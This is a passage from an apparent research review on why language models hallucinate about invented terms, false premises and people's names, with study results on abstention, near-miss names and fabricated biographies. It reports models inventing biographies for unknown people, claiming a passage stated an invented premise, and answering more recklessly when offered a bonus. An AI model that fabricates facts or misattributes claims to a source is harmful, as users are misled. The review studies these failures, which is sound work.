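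We would expect this contrast with PhantomBench if models detect unfamiliar names more easily than false or missing facts. When asked outright, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemini 2.5 Pro identified nearly all the invented terms, while other models caught few of the false premises about real things. However, the studies also used different measures, and a subtle misconception about how something works is harder to spot than an error about Goethe's mother.

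A weak check on premises can do harm. Suppose a check has an AUROC of 0.65 and its scores follow a normal curve in each group. If developers set it to catch half of the false premises, it will also flag about 29% of the sound questions. If a quarter of all questions are flawed, it will give about 22 false alarms per 100 questions and only 12 or 13 correct warnings. This is one way to understand the conclusion in the subtitle of the first of these papers, that weak verification of presuppositions makes general question answering worse.

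Models can also detect that information is missing and then accept an invented premise that supplies it. In an example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a problem describes 14 items but gives no price. A model replied that the total could not be determined when asked for it "given that Jones was born in Ohio", but answered $42 when asked for it "given that Jones sells each of them for $3". Answering $42 is a reasonable way to treat a hypothetical, so the example alone is weak evidence of a fault. It is more worrying that models answering questions about a passage sometimes wrote that the passage itself stated the invented premise.

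### Synthetic names and near misses

In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested three commercial models on people's names in October 2026. They paired 995 of the most viewed people on Wikipedia with up to four control names each. One kept the first name, another kept the surname, a third changed the full name by a single edit, and a fourth was an unrelated synthetic name matched for region and gender. For each name, they asked the model whether it knew of a specific real person with exactly that name, and told it not to guess.

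| Name and response | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public figure, model claims to know | 92.7% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Synthetic name, model claims to know | 5.1% | 19.9% | 14.5% |
| Same first name, model claims to know | 4.0% | 18.5% | 13.8% |
| Same surname, model claims to know | 3.3% | 11.0% | 9.3% |
| Near miss, model gives the famous person's name | 66.0% | 95.3% | 79.2% |

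The claims to know synthetic names aren't all errors. Wang and Song excluded a name only if it belonged to someone whose Wikidata entry linked to ten or more Wikipedia pages or similar sites. The name of a minor footballer with Wikipedia pages in three languages could have stayed in, and a model that recognised him would be right.

The near-miss figures measure how often models detected a resemblance, not how often they made errors, because the prompt instructed them to name a similar person if they didn't know the exact name.

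Another part of the study better shows whether models confuse the two people. Wang and Song inserted the names into short texts, such as one about somebody who had recently joined a community choir, and asked for the person's occupation based only on the text. The correct answer was that the text didn't give one. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the remembered occupation 17.0% of the time for a public figure's exact name, about 1% of the time for a near-miss name, and never for names that shared only a first name or surname. Although Luna usually noticed the resemblance, it hardly ever transferred the famous person's details to the misspelt name. The other two models never filled in a remembered occupation, even for exact names, so this test can't show whether they confuse near-miss names with the famous ones.

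When a text left out a detail about someone with a famous name, Luna sometimes filled the gap with what it knew about the famous person. Almost all the details it supplied (98.6%) were true of that person, but they were mistakes because the text might have been about a namesake. When the text contradicted what Luna knew, it always followed the text. Offering a bonus for specific answers raised the rate of these mistakes for occupations from 17.0% to 29.3%, which is consistent with the argument about incentives. Adding one sentence warning that the person might only share a name with someone famous reduced the rate to zero.

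### Confident biographies of the wrong person

Common names cause a different problem. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about 4,685 people and things. Each prompt gave the name with a short description, such as a professor's field and university, and told the model to reply "unknown" if it didn't recognise the entity. Their score, NameRank, is the share of models that produce at least one specific, true fact not in the prompt.

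Of the replies that weren't refusals, 84,518 contained such a fact and 43,831 (34%) did not. The latter include vague replies, replies that only repeated the description, and confident biographies of the wrong person or a nonexistent one. Li and Shi don't count these biographies separately. One group of models never replied "unknown" and always wrote a biography. The most extreme cases were entirely fabricated biographies of little-known researchers with common names.

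These researchers are hard to classify as either familiar or unfamiliar. A name like Wei Zhang appears constantly in training text, but that text may never mention this particular Wei Zhang. A signal that responds to the name could therefore be strong even though the person is unfamiliar. The prompt also gives the model enough information to write a plausible biography. Replies without a true fact had an average similarity in meaning to the reference answer of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match, not far below the 0.88 for replies that contained a true fact. A reader who checks only whether a biography is about the right field would therefore miss most of these errors.

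Almost no model earned any credit on fictional people, but these scores reveal little about abstention because a refusal and an invented biography both score zero. In a second, more informative experiment, Li and Shi showed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro pairs of names and asked which they knew more about, allowing them to answer "neither". In 684 pairs of a fictional entity and one the model knew, a model preferred the fictional one or rated the two equal only once. When both were fictional, the models answered "neither" at least 95% of the time. As with PhantomBench's direct question about existence, models seldom accept an invented name when the question explicitly allows for not knowing it.

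### Whether fame itself misleads models

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* found that models made fewer errors on questions about pairs of scientists when the wrong answer was famous. If models simply preferred familiar names, they would make more errors in those cases. The researchers scored each scientist's fame from the page views, length and external links of their Wikipedia page. All eight model settings had the same pattern, and the table shows error rates for three of them.

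| Model | Wrong candidate more famous | Wrong candidate not more famous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 17.4% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 34.7% | 41.3% |

The researchers conclude that the errors come from links between a person and a particular award, institution or field, rather than from fame itself. This fits Cheang and colleagues' account of associated hallucinations.

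However, the design of the questions may partly explain the result. Each description fits both scientists except for one fact that rules out the wrong candidate. The more a model has learned about that candidate, the more easily it can use that fact. This benefit could outweigh a bias towards famous names, so the test shows only that any such bias is too weak to dominate. Because all the scientists are real, the test also can't show whether a model would choose a famous name over an invented one.

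In Li and Shi's comparisons, the models' rankings of what they knew correlated at 0.72 to 0.76 with how widely each name was known across all 36 models. The rankings had almost no relation to how well the same model had described the entities it knew, but this is less striking because the description scores also depended on how detailed the reference answers were. In a few pairs, the model had failed to describe the more widely known entity but could describe the other. The models then claimed to know the more famous one better in at most 9% of cases, and declined to choose in 35–64%. These percentages are rough, since there were only 14 to 69 such pairs per model. The results suggest that fame influences a model's judgments of what it knows, but that a model seldom relies on fame alone when it has nothing to recall.

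### Newer models and looking things up

PhantomBench includes no model released after 2025, and there is little comparable evidence for newer ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, on factual questions without outside sources, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error. This looks more like a greater tendency to answer than a better ability to tell which questions it can answer correctly. The card has no separate section on false premises, although Anthropic included one in an earlier card.

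Jung and Gonen didn't measure how much web search helps models abstain on invented concepts. The nearest comparison is the study of scientists, in which the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate at low reasoning then fell from 23.9% to 0.2%, and six of the eight model settings produced no errors.

That is the best case for a search, because the profiles contained the decisive fact. A search for Wilson Brown might return pages about other people with that name. When the pages don't contain the fact, as with Obama's first dentist, the model has to treat its absence as a reason to abstain. Wang and Song used texts to test something similar, and one of the three models sometimes supplied the missing information from memory.

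### Which errors resemble human fluency errors

The wording of the question probably explains some of the models' errors better than familiarity does, even though they resemble the errors of people who mistake fluency for knowledge or fame. GPT-OSS 20B explained the meaning of terms but denied that the same terms existed when asked directly. If the terms themselves had seemed familiar, it should have accepted them in both cases.

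Models' claims to recognise synthetic names look like human over-claiming, but Wang and Song's controls are evidence against fluency as the cause. All three models claimed to know names with a borrowed famous surname less often than wholly synthetic names, even though a famous surname should make a name seem more familiar. One possible reason is that more of the wholly synthetic names belonged to real people whom the models recognised.

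Models' biographies of the wrong person are the closest match to the false-fame experiment. A model trained on thousands of documents containing the name "Wei Zhang" may respond to the name without identifying which person it refers to, much as people in the experiment responded to names they could no longer place. The comparison holds only if the name's familiarity causes the error. If the model would write an equally confident biography for a rare name with the same description, it is just elaborating on the prompt. Researchers could test this by giving a model common and rare invented names with identical descriptions. To follow the original experiment more closely, they could train a model on lists of invented names, with no information about them, and later ask it which ones belong to famous people.
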